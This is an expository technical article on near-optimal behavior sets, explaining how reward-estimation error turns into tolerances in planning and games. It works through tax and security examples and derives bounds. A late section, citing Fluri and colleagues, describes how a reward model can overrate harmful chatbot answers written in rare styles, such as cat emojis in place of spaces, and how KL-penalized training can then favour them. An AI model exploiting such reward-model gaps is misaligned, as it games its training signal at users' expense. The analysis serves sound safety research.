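# Near-optimal behavior sets as a model of reward uncertainty

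## What does it mean to treat every near-optimal policy as possible?

A near-optimal behavior set contains every way an agent could act that comes close to the best it could do, according to someone's estimate of its goals. Game theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers use these sets when one party must commit to a plan before another responds, and knows the other's goals only roughly. For example, a tax authority sets rates before households decide how much to work, and airport police fix a patrol schedule before an attacker picks a terminal. Both can estimate what the other side wants, but their estimates will be somewhat off.

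### States, policies and a learned reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*, which brings a reward and moves the world to a new state that depends partly on chance. For example, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tests tax schedules in a small simulated economy, where a taxpayer's state includes its position on a map and the resources and money it holds. Its actions are to move, gather resources, trade and build houses, all of which require labor and may bring income. Its reward at each step is the change in its utility, which rises with after-tax money and falls with labor.

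A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Economists also use the word for what governments do, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so here a government's choice is called a *plan*. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9.

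In the simulation, the researchers wrote the taxpayers' rewards themselves. A real authority has to infer them from behavior, so it works with a *learned reward*, r̂, in place of the true reward r. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has varied the tax so little that past data could not show what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. Here the government is the *planner*, the party that commits first, and the consumers are the *modelled agents*. The forecast depends on the estimated preferences, but different reward functions can explain the same observed choices equally well. A modelled agent can also be a machine, such as a robot trained on the learned reward itself.

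### The set and the objective

Write x for the plan, π for the agent's policy, and Ĵ(π, x) for the return of π under the learned reward once the planner has committed to x. The *shortfall* of π is the distance between the best available return and its own. The near-optimal set holds every policy whose shortfall is at most ε:

N(x, ε) = { π : max over π′ of Ĵ(π′, x) − Ĵ(π, x) ≤ ε }

The planner has a payoff of its own, U(x, π), such as tax revenue or social welfare. It scores each plan by the worst payoff that any policy in the set would give it, and picks the plan with the best score:

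max over x of [ min over π in N(x, ε) of U(x, π) ]

In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) write the objective in this max-min form for any set of behaviors the planner wants to guard against. The near-optimal set is one example.

Suppose that under some tax schedule a household's best return is 100, from full-time work with overtime. Dropping the overtime gives 98, pushing income into next year gives 97.5, and quitting gives 80. With ε = 3, the tax authority must consider every policy with an expected return of at least 97. These include working overtime, dropping it, and deferring income, as well as mixtures such as quitting with probability 0.15 and otherwise working overtime, which lowers the expected return by exactly 3. The authority calculates its revenue under each policy and evaluates the schedule by the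 lowest result. Changing the schedule changes all the returns, so the authority must recompute the set for each schedule it considers.

The planner takes the minimum because it has no grounds for ruling out the worst case, not because the agent wishes it harm. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), who applied the idea to airport security, say explicitly in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that the follower need not pay attention to the leader's reward.

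### Samuelson's game

The appendix of Zhao and colleagues' paper includes a two-by-two game that they call Samuelson's game. It shows how much a small tolerance can matter. The planner chooses a row and the modelled agent chooses a column. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| **B** | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The column player gets 100 from L and 99 from R, whichever row the planner chooses. An exact maximizer therefore plays L, and the planner's best response is T, which gives the planner 100 instead of 99.

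Allowing a shortfall of 1 adds R to the set and lowers the worst-case value of T to 50, while B still yields 99 in either column. By choosing B, the planner gives up one unit in the expected case and avoids a loss of fifty in the other. Only the column player's preference for L, by one unit in a hundred, had ruled out that second case.

Zhao and colleagues put the switch from T to B at ε = 1, which is right if the column player must pick a single column. But policies can randomize, which makes the switch come much earlier. A column player who chooses R with probability q has a shortfall of q, so the near-optimal set contains every q up to ε. T's worst-case value is then 100 − 50ε, which falls below B's value of 99 once ε exceeds 0.02. Mixing the two rows does not help the planner, because playing T with probability p gives a worst-case value of 99 + p(1 − 50ε), which is highest at p = 1 below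 the threshold and at p = 0 above it.

The best-known alternative description of a fallible agent is *quantal response*, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's value and λ measures the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact maximizer. In Samuelson's game, a column player with λ = 1 chooses R about 27 percent of the time, so T earns about 86.6 on average and B is clearly better. T is better only when λ exceeds roughly 3.9, which brings the probability of R below 0.02.

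If the planner knows λ, quantal response gives it one probability distribution over behaviors and so one average to maximize, whereas the near-optimal set gives a range of behaviors without probabilities. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) say in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that the advantage of the worst-case approach is that it requires much less prior knowledge of the agent. The two descriptions are often used together in practice, because the softmax formula behind quantal response is also a standard assumption for fitting the reward. In the model in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for instance, the observed agent follows a softmax policy, and the analyst looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely.

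### Between full trust and no trust

At ε = 0, the planner assumes that the learned reward is correct and that the agent maximizes it without error. At very large ε, it assumes neither. The set then contains every policy, and the best plan is the *maximin plan*, which has the best worst-case result over everything the agent might do. Pita and colleagues show that ε is always large enough when it equals twice the agent's largest absolute payoff, since the payoffs of two replies can't differ by more than that. This value can be far larger than necessary. In Samuelson's game it is 200, although the set already contains every reply at ε = 1.

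As ε increases between these ends, the set only grows, so the worst-case value can only fall or stay level. Gan and colleagues prove that this value always lies between the planner's maximin value and its value against an exact maximizer who breaks ties in the planner's favor. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, these bounds are equal. Pita and colleagues show that ε makes no difference in such a game, because any mistake by the agent benefits the planner. The near-optimal set is useful in games where interests partly coincide.

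Even at ε = 0, the agent's reply may not be determined, since several replies may be equally good for it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader (here the planner) commits first and a follower (the modelled agent) responds. The usual convention is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows how fragile that convention is. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal plan is either a single definite action or a randomized plan at which the follower has another, equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. The leader can usually shift the plan slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the helpful reply, but the smaller the shift, the less payoff a careless follower loses by choosing the other reply.

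*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) keeps ε at zero but drops the assumption that ties are broken in the leader's favor, so its leader prepares for the worst of the followers' exact equilibria. That would not help in Samuelson's game, because the column player has a unique best reply to T and there are no ties to guard against. T still fails there once the shortfall may exceed 0.02.

The boundary of the set also needs care when ε is positive. Gan and colleagues admit only replies whose shortfall is strictly below the tolerance, and they construct a game to show why. If the leader always plays its favorite action in this game, the follower has a harmful reply whose shortfall exactly equals the tolerance. Moving a little probability to another action pushes the shortfall above the tolerance, which rules the reply out. The leader wants to move as little probability as possible, but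 if it moves none, the harmful reply is allowed again, so no best plan exists. This problem arises only when the follower must choose a single action. If the follower may randomize, the permitted probability of the harmful reply varies continuously with the leader's plan, so the "at most ε" in the definition above doesn't cause this problem.

### Why an agent would fall short

The planner's reward estimate r̂ may be wrong. A household that values its evenings more than r̂ reflects will drop the overtime. The household has made no mistake, and its choice falls short only when measured by r̂. A limit on the error in r̂ also limits this apparent shortfall, so the near-optimal set can serve as a model of reward uncertainty. In Samuelson's game, errors of half a unit in opposite directions on the payoffs to L and R are enough to make the column player indifferent between them.

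When optimization is imperfect, r̂ is right but the household still earns less reward than it could, because it follows a rule of thumb or never finds the time to work out the best course. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) offers a reason to think such losses stay moderate, which is that people who optimize badly can still learn to avoid actions that lead to large losses.

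An agent may also pursue the right reward perfectly but misunderstand the plan, such as the tax rates or patrols. Pita and colleagues model this using the psychological finding that people start by assuming all possibilities are equally likely and are slow to move away from that assumption. If the police choose one patrol with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, an observer who gives half the weight to the starting assumption believes the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. Zhao and colleagues note that in some games, the leader's loss does not shrink toward zero even when the follower's error about the plan does.

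Zhao and colleagues also consider agents who look beyond the current game. For example, a taxpayer might work less this year in the hope of lower rates next year, which would also look like a shortfall to the planner.

Gan and colleagues regard it as a strength that the set requires no diagnosis. Any of these causes, or a mixture of them, makes behavior suboptimal by some amount, and the planner needs to know only that amount. This is convenient for a planner who knows little, but one who knows the cause loses information by including it in ε. Pita and colleagues gave misperception its own parameter, since the direction of people's errors is known from psychology, and used ε for the remaining imprecision.

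### Where the idea came from

Game theorists had long studied approximate equilibria in games where everyone moves at once. Pita and colleagues extended this tolerance for near-optimal choices to games where one side commits first, because software that had been scheduling security staff at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007 assumed a perfectly rational attacker, and human attackers are not perfectly rational. Their method, COBRA, protects the defender against the attacker's most harmful ε-optimal reply.

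In 2019 Peysakhovich and colleagues applied the same idea to forecasting. An analyst with records of bids under one set of auction rules may want to predict revenue under another. The standard method infers the bidders' valuations and solves for the new equilibrium. Peysakhovich and colleagues instead considered all approximate equilibria and reported the best and worst revenue among them as bounds on the forecast. In mathematical optimization, *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) addresses a closely related problem, in which a planner's constraints, such as a capacity limit, must hold for every near-optimal reply. The follow-up, *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* (2020), calls those replies the "near-optimal set".

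In work first circulated in 2021, Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to many agents who also respond to one another. The set then contains approximate equilibria, meaning joint behavior in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own behavior. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) to train a tax planner against the worst equilibria their algorithm could find.

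In 2023, Gan and colleagues developed a systematic theory for one leader and one follower. They established when a robust plan exists and analyzed how its value depends on the tolerance, how hard it is to compute and how many samples it takes to learn. Yang and Zhang (2024) extended the concept to persuasion, where the planner chooses what information to reveal. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extended it to contracts, where an employer pays by results because it cannot observe the worker's effort, and must allow for any effort that is nearly the best for the worker under the contract.

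## How does an error in the reward translate into lost return?

When a tax authority has a household's preferences slightly wrong, the household's choices appear to fall short of optimal by an amount that depends on the size of the error at each step and on how long the error can build up. Gan and colleagues note in a footnote that an error of δ in the follower's payoffs leads to shortfalls of order δ, but they don't give the constant. A planner needs the constant to set ε, and a short proof is enough to derive it.

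### From reward error to shortfall

Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by at most δ for every state and action, leaving aside whether anyone can know such a δ. We hold the plan x fixed and omit it from the notation. Let J(π) be the return of policy π under the true reward r, and Ĵ(π) its return under the learned reward r̂. The planner predicts π̂, which is optimal under r̂, but the agent follows π\*, which is optimal under r. We want to bound the shortfall of π\* under the learned reward, Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π\*).

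Start by scoring a single policy under both rewards. The states and actions are the same either way, so the two scores differ by at most δ at the first step, γδ at the next, then γ²δ, and so on. These terms add up to δ/(1−γ), so for every policy π

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δ/(1−γ).

Adding and subtracting the true returns of both policies splits the shortfall into three brackets:

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π\*) = [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)]

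The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π\* is the best policy under r. Each outer bracket compares one policy's scores under the two rewards, so it is at most δ/(1−γ). Therefore

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π\*) ≤ 2δ/(1−γ).

With ε = 2δ/(1−γ), the near-optimal set contains the agent's true policy, so the planner's payoff from a plan is at least the plan's worst-case value over that set. This guarantee holds for each plan separately, so δ has to bound the reward error under every plan being considered, including tax rates that nobody has tried.

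In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) follow the same steps in the opposite direction to find how much an agent loses in the real environment if it learned its policy in an approximate model. Their argument applies here with the two rewards swapped, because the proof doesn't depend on which reward is the true one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same bound for rewards inferred from demonstrations.

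If the agent stops κ short of its own optimum, the middle bracket can be as large as κ, and the tolerance becomes 2δ/(1−γ) + κ. If the process lasts H steps without discounting, each outer bracket is at most δH, and the tolerance becomes 2δH.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95. The highest possible return is 1/(1−0.95) = 20, and ε is 2 × 0.05/0.05 = 2. A reward error of 5 percent of the scale therefore gives a tolerance of 10 percent of the maximum return. The ratio of ε to the maximum return is 2δ for any discount factor, but ε itself grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.99 it is 10, enough to forgo the maximum reward for ten steps.

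The results above assume that the planner has a correct model of how actions lead to new states. Lobel and Parr also treat the case where the model is wrong. Suppose the model puts 1 percent of the probability on the wrong next states at every step. In the example above, the gap between a single policy's two scores can then reach about 4.0 instead of 1, so the tolerance rises from 2 to about 8.1. The older bound they improve on would give 9.6. Small errors in the dynamics can thus reduce the return more than the reward error does.

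### Why the factor is two

Half the tolerance is not enough, because a near-optimal set compares two policies, and the error can raise the return of one while lowering the return of the other. The smaller bound, δ/(1−γ), covers only the best achievable return, which changes by at most that amount when the reward changes by δ. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) derives this bound for rewards rebuilt from a limited set of basis functions.

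Take an agent that chooses between two actions at every step, forever:

| | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **B** | 0.45 | 0.50 |

No entry in the learned reward is off by more than 0.05. Under the true reward the actions tie, so always choosing B is optimal. Under the learned reward, always choosing B falls 0.10 short of the optimum at every step, which at γ = 0.95 adds up to 0.10/0.05 = 2 and equals the bound. If B's reward is raised by 0.001 under both reward functions to break the tie, the agent strictly prefers B under the true reward, and its shortfall under the learned reward is still 1.98.

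The example depends on errors in opposite directions. If the estimate had been 0.05 too high for both actions, it would also have shown a tie, and the planner would have known that the agent might choose B. A maximum error of δ doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Which errors matter

The *occupancy measure* d_π of a policy π does distinguish them. Its entry d_π(s, a) is the discounted expected number of times that π takes action a in state s. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure because return is linear in it. The return of π is the sum over all states and actions of d_π(s, a) times the reward, and the entries of d_π always add up to 1/(1−γ).

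Let e(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) be the error. Then

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π\*) = [J(π̂) − J(π\*)] + Σ e(s, a) · [d_π̂(s, a) − d_π\*(s, a)]

and since the first bracket is again zero or negative,

Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π\*) ≤ Σ e(s, a) · [d_π̂(s, a) − d_π\*(s, a)].

An error in the reward contributes to the lost return only where the predicted policy and the true one spend different amounts of time. The uniform bound of 2δ/(1−γ) follows if every error has size δ and the least favorable sign, because the absolute differences between two occupancy measures add up to at most 2/(1−γ).

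The shortfall reaches that maximum only if the two policies never take the same action in the same state, and the learned reward is too high by δ for every state-action pair π̂ visits and too low by δ for every pair π\* visits. The table above meets both conditions because it has only one state and two actions. If the two policies instead coincide for 90 percent of the discounted time, then with γ = 0.95 the absolute differences add up to 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4, and errors of 0.05 can produce a shortfall of at most 0.2, a tenth of what the uniform bound allows. The planner can't use this result to set ε to 0.2, though, because π\* is unknown, and so is its overlap with π̂.

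If the learned reward is too high by a constant c everywhere, the error cancels whatever the agent does, because the sum is c times the difference between two totals that both equal 1/(1−γ). This makes it easy to improve on the uniform bound. Suppose r̂ is too high everywhere, by between 0.40 and 0.50. Without a correction, δ is 0.50 and ε is 20, so every policy is in the set. Subtracting 0.45 from r̂ leaves errors of at most 0.05 and brings ε back to 2 without changing which policies r̂ favors. In general, the δ in the bound can be half the distance between the largest and smallest errors, so the planner needs to know only that distance.

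This helps when rewards are learned from human comparisons. In the model of *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so the data do not determine a common offset. The offset does not affect the paper's analysis, because it cancels when the average reward error under one policy is subtracted from the average under another.

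*Potential-based shaping* is a larger family of harmless errors. Pick any bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ measures closeness to a goal, the added term typically rewards progress and penalizes retreat. Along any path, the discounted terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) term cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, and the same happens for every later state, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is constant. If the process stops after H steps, a final term γ^H Φ(s_H) remains, and shaping shifts every policy's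 return equally only if that term is the same for all policies.

Karwowski and colleagues' geometry gives the number of directions in which an error in the reward doesn't affect any comparison between policies. A reward function on |S| states and |A| actions has |S| × |A| entries, but the occupancy measures of all policies lie in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A|−1). That leaves |S| directions with no effect. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 100 directions out of 400, and with 2 actions it is 100 out of 200.

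*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) lists all the changes to a reward that leave the ordering of policies intact: shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and any redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps each action's expected reward the same. Multiplication does, however, change the size of a shortfall. If the planner's reward r̂ is exactly twice the agent's reward r, an agent that perfectly maximizes r has no shortfall under r̂, however large the gap between the two rewards. But an agent that falls κ short of the optimum under r falls 2κ short under r̂.

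Skalse and colleagues also warn that two rewards can be close together and still disagree completely about which policies are better. For example, if the estimate is a reward function multiplied by 0.01 and the truth is the same function multiplied by −0.01, the two are close but rank all policies in opposite order. The containment result still holds here because ε is an absolute amount. If the original rewards lay between −1 and 1 and reached at least one of those limits, δ is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.04/(1−γ). Returns under the estimate differ by at most 0.02/(1−γ), so the set contains every policy, as it should. A value of δ therefore means little until the planner compares it with the differences in return between policies.

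The uniform bound is also loose when large errors are rare. Gleave and colleagues prove a version that replaces the maximum error with the average error over a reference distribution of transitions. The shortfall is then at most 2K/(1−γ) times that average, where K limits how many times more often either optimal policy makes a transition, at any given time, than the reference distribution does. With an average error of 0.01, K = 3 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 1.2, even if a few entries are badly wrong. Finding a small K requires knowing roughly which transitions each optimal policy makes. With a uniform reference distribution, K can be as large as |S|² × |A|, or 40,000 in the example with 100 states and 4 actions.

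In the extreme case, an error in the reward may not affect return at all. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the state, all policies earn the same return, so no error in r̂ can cause a loss.

### Several agents at once

Taxpayers respond to one another as well as to the tax schedule, so the planner often has to predict an equilibrium. Errors about different agents do not compound, because an equilibrium condition applies to one agent at a time, with everyone else's behavior held fixed.

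Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove this for games whose payoffs can only be estimated by running a simulator, such as models of ad auctions or energy markets. Their errors come from sampling noise, but the proof works for errors of any origin. Let every agent's estimated payoff û be within δ of its true payoff u for every combination of actions. Averaging over randomized actions cannot increase the error. Now take an exact equilibrium s of the true game, and let s′ be the same behavior except that one agent has switched to whatever looks best for it in the estimated game. Then

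û(s′) − û(s) ≤ [u(s′) + δ] − [u(s) − δ] ≤ 2δ

where the last step holds because no switch is profitable in the true game. Every exact equilibrium of the true game is therefore a 2δ-equilibrium of the estimated one, with two agents or two thousand. Here δ is an error in the payoff of the whole game. If the game unfolds over time and δ is an error per step, the tolerance is 2δ/(1−γ), as before.

The tolerance is necessary because the exact equilibria of the estimated game may include none of the true ones. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that small changes in payoffs can create or destroy equilibria. They also apply the argument in the other direction, from the estimated game back to the true one, and find that every 2δ-equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4δ-equilibrium of the true game. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes these results in terms of recall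 and precision. The 2δ set has perfect recall because it contains every true equilibrium, and approximate precision because everything else in it is an approximate equilibrium of the true game.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives an example of such a guarantee with limited data. It treats the choice among three versions of the Go program AlphaGo as a game, with win rates estimated from 63 to 133 matches per pairing. One version is an equilibrium choice in the estimated game. Allowing an error of δ = 0.15 in each win rate, the paper concludes with a probability of at least 0.78 that the same choice is a 2δ-equilibrium of the real game. Even then, a player might raise its chance of winning by up to 2δ, or 30 percentage points, by switching to another version.

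Both directions of the result rely on an error bound that covers every combination of actions. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, examine an earlier algorithm that reduced simulation by no longer refining payoffs for combinations unlikely to be best responses. They construct a counterexample in which an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game is not an approximate equilibrium of the true game to the promised accuracy. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) extends the bound to games in which players move in sequence. Its proof similarly requires the estimated game to include each player's most profitable deviation.

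### One set for several kinds of fallible agent

Zhao and colleagues use a broader notion, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A hypothetical coordinator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows. Before learning the draw, each agent decides whether to follow it or commit to a fixed action of its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by opting out, and an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain more than ε. Agents may coordinate through shared information, as traders do when they react to the same news, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they randomize independently. The 2δ argument still holds, because opting out only replaces one distribution over combinations of actions with another, and the average error is at most δ under both.

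Their Proposition 1 claims that one such set can hold agents with unexpected payoffs, imperfect optimization or an eye on later games, in any combination. It allows an error of up to γ_s in an agent's payoffs, a gain of up to γ_p that the agent could still make by switching, and a discount factor γ_m for what happens after the current game. Writing ‖u‖ for the agent's largest absolute payoff, the paper prints the tolerance

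ε = max{ ‖u‖/(1−γ_m), γ_s, 2γ_p }.

The reward and optimization terms are easy to check. Consider agents with no interest in later games, and drop the horizon term. Let x be the agents' joint behavior, x′ the same behavior after one agent opts out, û the agent's estimated payoff and u its true payoff. Then

û(x′) − û(x) ≤ [u(x′) + γ_s] − [u(x) − γ_s] = [u(x′) − u(x)] + 2γ_s ≤ γ_p + 2γ_s.

The result differs from the printed formula in two ways. First, the factor 2 multiplies the reward error, because that error enters on both sides of the comparison. The term for imperfect optimization, γ_p, has no such factor, since it is by definition the gain that the agent fails to obtain. Second, the two terms are added. Their maximum would be too small, because an agent can have unexpected preferences and also pursue them carelessly.

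The paper's own proof also supports a gap of 2ε for a reward error of ε, because its last inequality adds ε to one side and subtracts ε from the other. Mishra and colleagues state the corresponding result for Nash equilibria with the constants derived here: a γ-equilibrium of the true game is a (2δ + γ)-equilibrium of the estimated one.

A single agent with two actions is enough to see the difference:

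| | Estimated payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Here γ_s is 0.10. Let γ_p be 0.05, which is just enough for the agent to settle for B. By the estimate, B falls short by 0.25, which equals 2 × 0.10 + 0.05. The printed formula without its horizon term allows max{0.10, 0.10} = 0.10. A planner who used it would rule out certain B, which is exactly what this agent does. The slip leaves the idea of the proposition intact, since a slightly larger set of the same kind does contain all these agents. Nor does it affect the paper's experiments, which treat ε as a setting to tune and even try negative values, which the formula could never produce. (The proof also asserts the converse, that every approximate equilibrium comes from some small reward error, which is a separate claim.)

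The horizon term has the opposite fault. If payoffs are never negative, no agent can gain more than ‖u‖ by switching, and ‖u‖/(1−γ_m) is at least that large. Including this term in the maximum therefore makes the containment trivially true, because the set contains every possible joint behavior.

A more careful count gives something usable. Let payoffs lie between 0 and U. What the agent expects from later rounds is worth between 0 and γ_m U/(1−γ_m), so that is the most it would sacrifice now for the sake of the future. The full tolerance becomes

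ε = 2γ_s + γ_p + γ_m U/(1−γ_m).

The last term is about 0.11 U at γ_m = 0.1 and reaches U at γ_m = 0.5, where the set again excludes nothing. This limits what a planner can predict from current payoffs alone, because an agent that cares enough about the next round may give up its entire payoff in this one.

The planner is better off when the model covers the agent's future and only the agent's discount factor is uncertain. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, planning with a discount factor γ̂ when the true one is γ₀ adds at most |γ₀ − γ̂| / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)) to the shortfall. If the planner assumes 0.95 and the agent discounts at 0.96, the bound is 0.01/(0.04 × 0.05) = 5. This raises the tolerance in the running example from 2 to 7, out of a maximum return of 20.

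## Can the error of a learned reward be bounded in practice?

The tolerance 2δ/(1−γ) requires a δ that bounds the reward error for every state and action, including those that nobody has recorded. Training a reward model doesn't produce such a bound. Developers fit the model to data and check it on held-out examples from the same source, which gives an average error. That average can be small even when the model is badly wrong about a few states and actions.

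### From an average error to a tolerance

Let D be the distribution of the data over state-action pairs, and let α be the average absolute error of the learned reward under D, with rewards between 0 and 1. The error on any pair is at most α divided by that pair's probability, because a larger error would by itself push the average above α. With 100 states and 4 actions, even a uniform D gives each pair a probability of only 1/400. An average error of 0.01 then gives a bound of 4 on each pair's error, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

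The absolute errors over all pairs add up to at most α/min D, where min D is the probability of the rarest pair. Two occupancy measures differ by at most 1/(1−γ) in any entry. The shortfall of the agent's true policy is therefore at most

ε = α / ((1−γ) · min D).

At γ = 0.95, with even data and an average error of α = 0.01, ε is 80, four times the maximum return of 20. Reducing ε to 2 requires either an average error of 0.00025 or a guarantee that no error exceeds 0.05.

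Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, examine the same gap for an agent trained on the learned reward. Their measure of loss is the true return that the agent gives up, as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most α, as a share of the true reward's range, leads to a loss below some limit L. Their first result is encouraging. If D gives every pair a positive probability, some α above zero makes it safe. The first author, Lukas (2025), gives a sufficient condition in a summary of the paper:

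α < (1−γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · min D · L

The paper also shows that this condition is tight up to a factor of √2. The range of returns is at most 1/(1−γ) times the range of rewards, so even in the most favorable environment, 400 evenly covered pairs and L = 0.1 require α below 0.00018. A language model can give so many different responses that the rarest has a probability of practically zero, so the required α is also practically zero.

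### Where the data are thin

The second result starts with a fixed α and shows that a data distribution fails if some policy loses at least L and the pairs it visits make up less than α of the data. A reward model can then be exactly right on all other pairs but give these the highest reward in the environment. Each error is at most the full range of rewards, so the average error, as a fraction of that range, stays below α, yet the bad policy is optimal under the model.

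A planner that wants to predict an agent has the reverse problem. It has the learned reward r̂ and must work out which true rewards are compatible with the test result. The absolute error between two rewards doesn't depend on which one is true, so the same construction works with the roles swapped, provided α is now a share of the learned reward's range. Any policy whose pairs make up less than α of the data could therefore be optimal under the agent's true reward, however badly it scores under r̂.

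For example, suppose a household chooses each year between an ordinary tax return and 1,000 avoidance schemes. Half of the authority's data concern ordinary returns, and each scheme accounts for 0.05 percent. To the household, an ordinary return is worth 0.6, one particular scheme 0.9 and every other scheme 0.1. The reward model is correct except that it also assigns 0.1 to the good scheme, so its average error is 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004. The household uses the good scheme every year. Under the model, this earns 0.5 a year less than filing ordinary returns, or 10 less in total at γ = 0.95. If the authority mistakes 0.0004 for δ, it sets ε to 0.016. The resulting set includes only behavior that uses the scheme in at most 0.16 percent of (discounted) years.

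Collecting the data more evenly does not always help. Fluri and colleagues prove that every data distribution is unsafe if at least 1/α policies lose L or more and no two of them visit the same state-action pair, where α is the average error. Probabilities sum to one, so no distribution can put more than α on the pairs visited by each of these policies. For an average error of 1 percent, a hundred such policies are enough. Lukas argues that chatbots come close to meeting this condition. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the data. A reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no increase in its test error.

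For agents trained without a penalty, the paper also gives an exact test of safety, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy. But their coefficients depend on the true reward, which the planner does not know.

All these results concern the worst case, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how far worst-case failures explain the errors seen in practice. This matters to a planner who wants a likely forecast, but the containment guarantee requires excluding the bad reward models, which a low average error on held-out data does not do.

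### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often penalize an agent for moving away from a reference policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of answers, the reference is usually the model as it was before this training. The agent maximizes the learned return minus λ times a measure of distance from the reference.

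Both parts of the result still hold. A small enough average error guarantees that the agent does better than the reference policy, provided that the data cover every pair and that the reference minimizes the penalty but is not already the best policy under the penalized true reward. But for any fixed error, the data distribution is still unsafe if it gives too little probability to the pairs that some deterministic worst policy visits. The threshold for too little probability depends on the environment, the penalty and λ.

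For language models, the theorem requires that the reference policy give every response some probability, and that every prompt have a response with a low true reward that the reference very rarely gives. Lukas expects real models to meet both conditions. An example shows why the penalty offers so little protection. With the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r̂/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1, the reference almost always gives a response worth 1, and a harmful response worth 0 has a reference probability of one in a million. If the reward model scores the harmful response at 2.6, the trained policy gives it about 90 percent of the time, yet the mistake adds only 0.0000026 to the average error. Making the response ten times rarer raises the score needed for the same result by only 0.23, but cuts the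 response's weight in the average by a factor of ten.

### Distances that ignore harmless errors

A large error can also be harmless, as with potential-based shaping. Two distances between reward functions try to measure only the errors that matter.

Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward r with a standard version,

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ],

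where the expectation is over states S and S′ and an action A drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential added to r cancels out of this expression. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a reference distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1−ρ)/2). Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the distance ignores both shaping and scale. The theorem that goes with it bounds the return lost by following the wrong reward's optimal policy. With r̂ as the yardstick, it gives the tolerance

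ε = 16K · ‖r̂‖₂ · EPIC / (1−γ).

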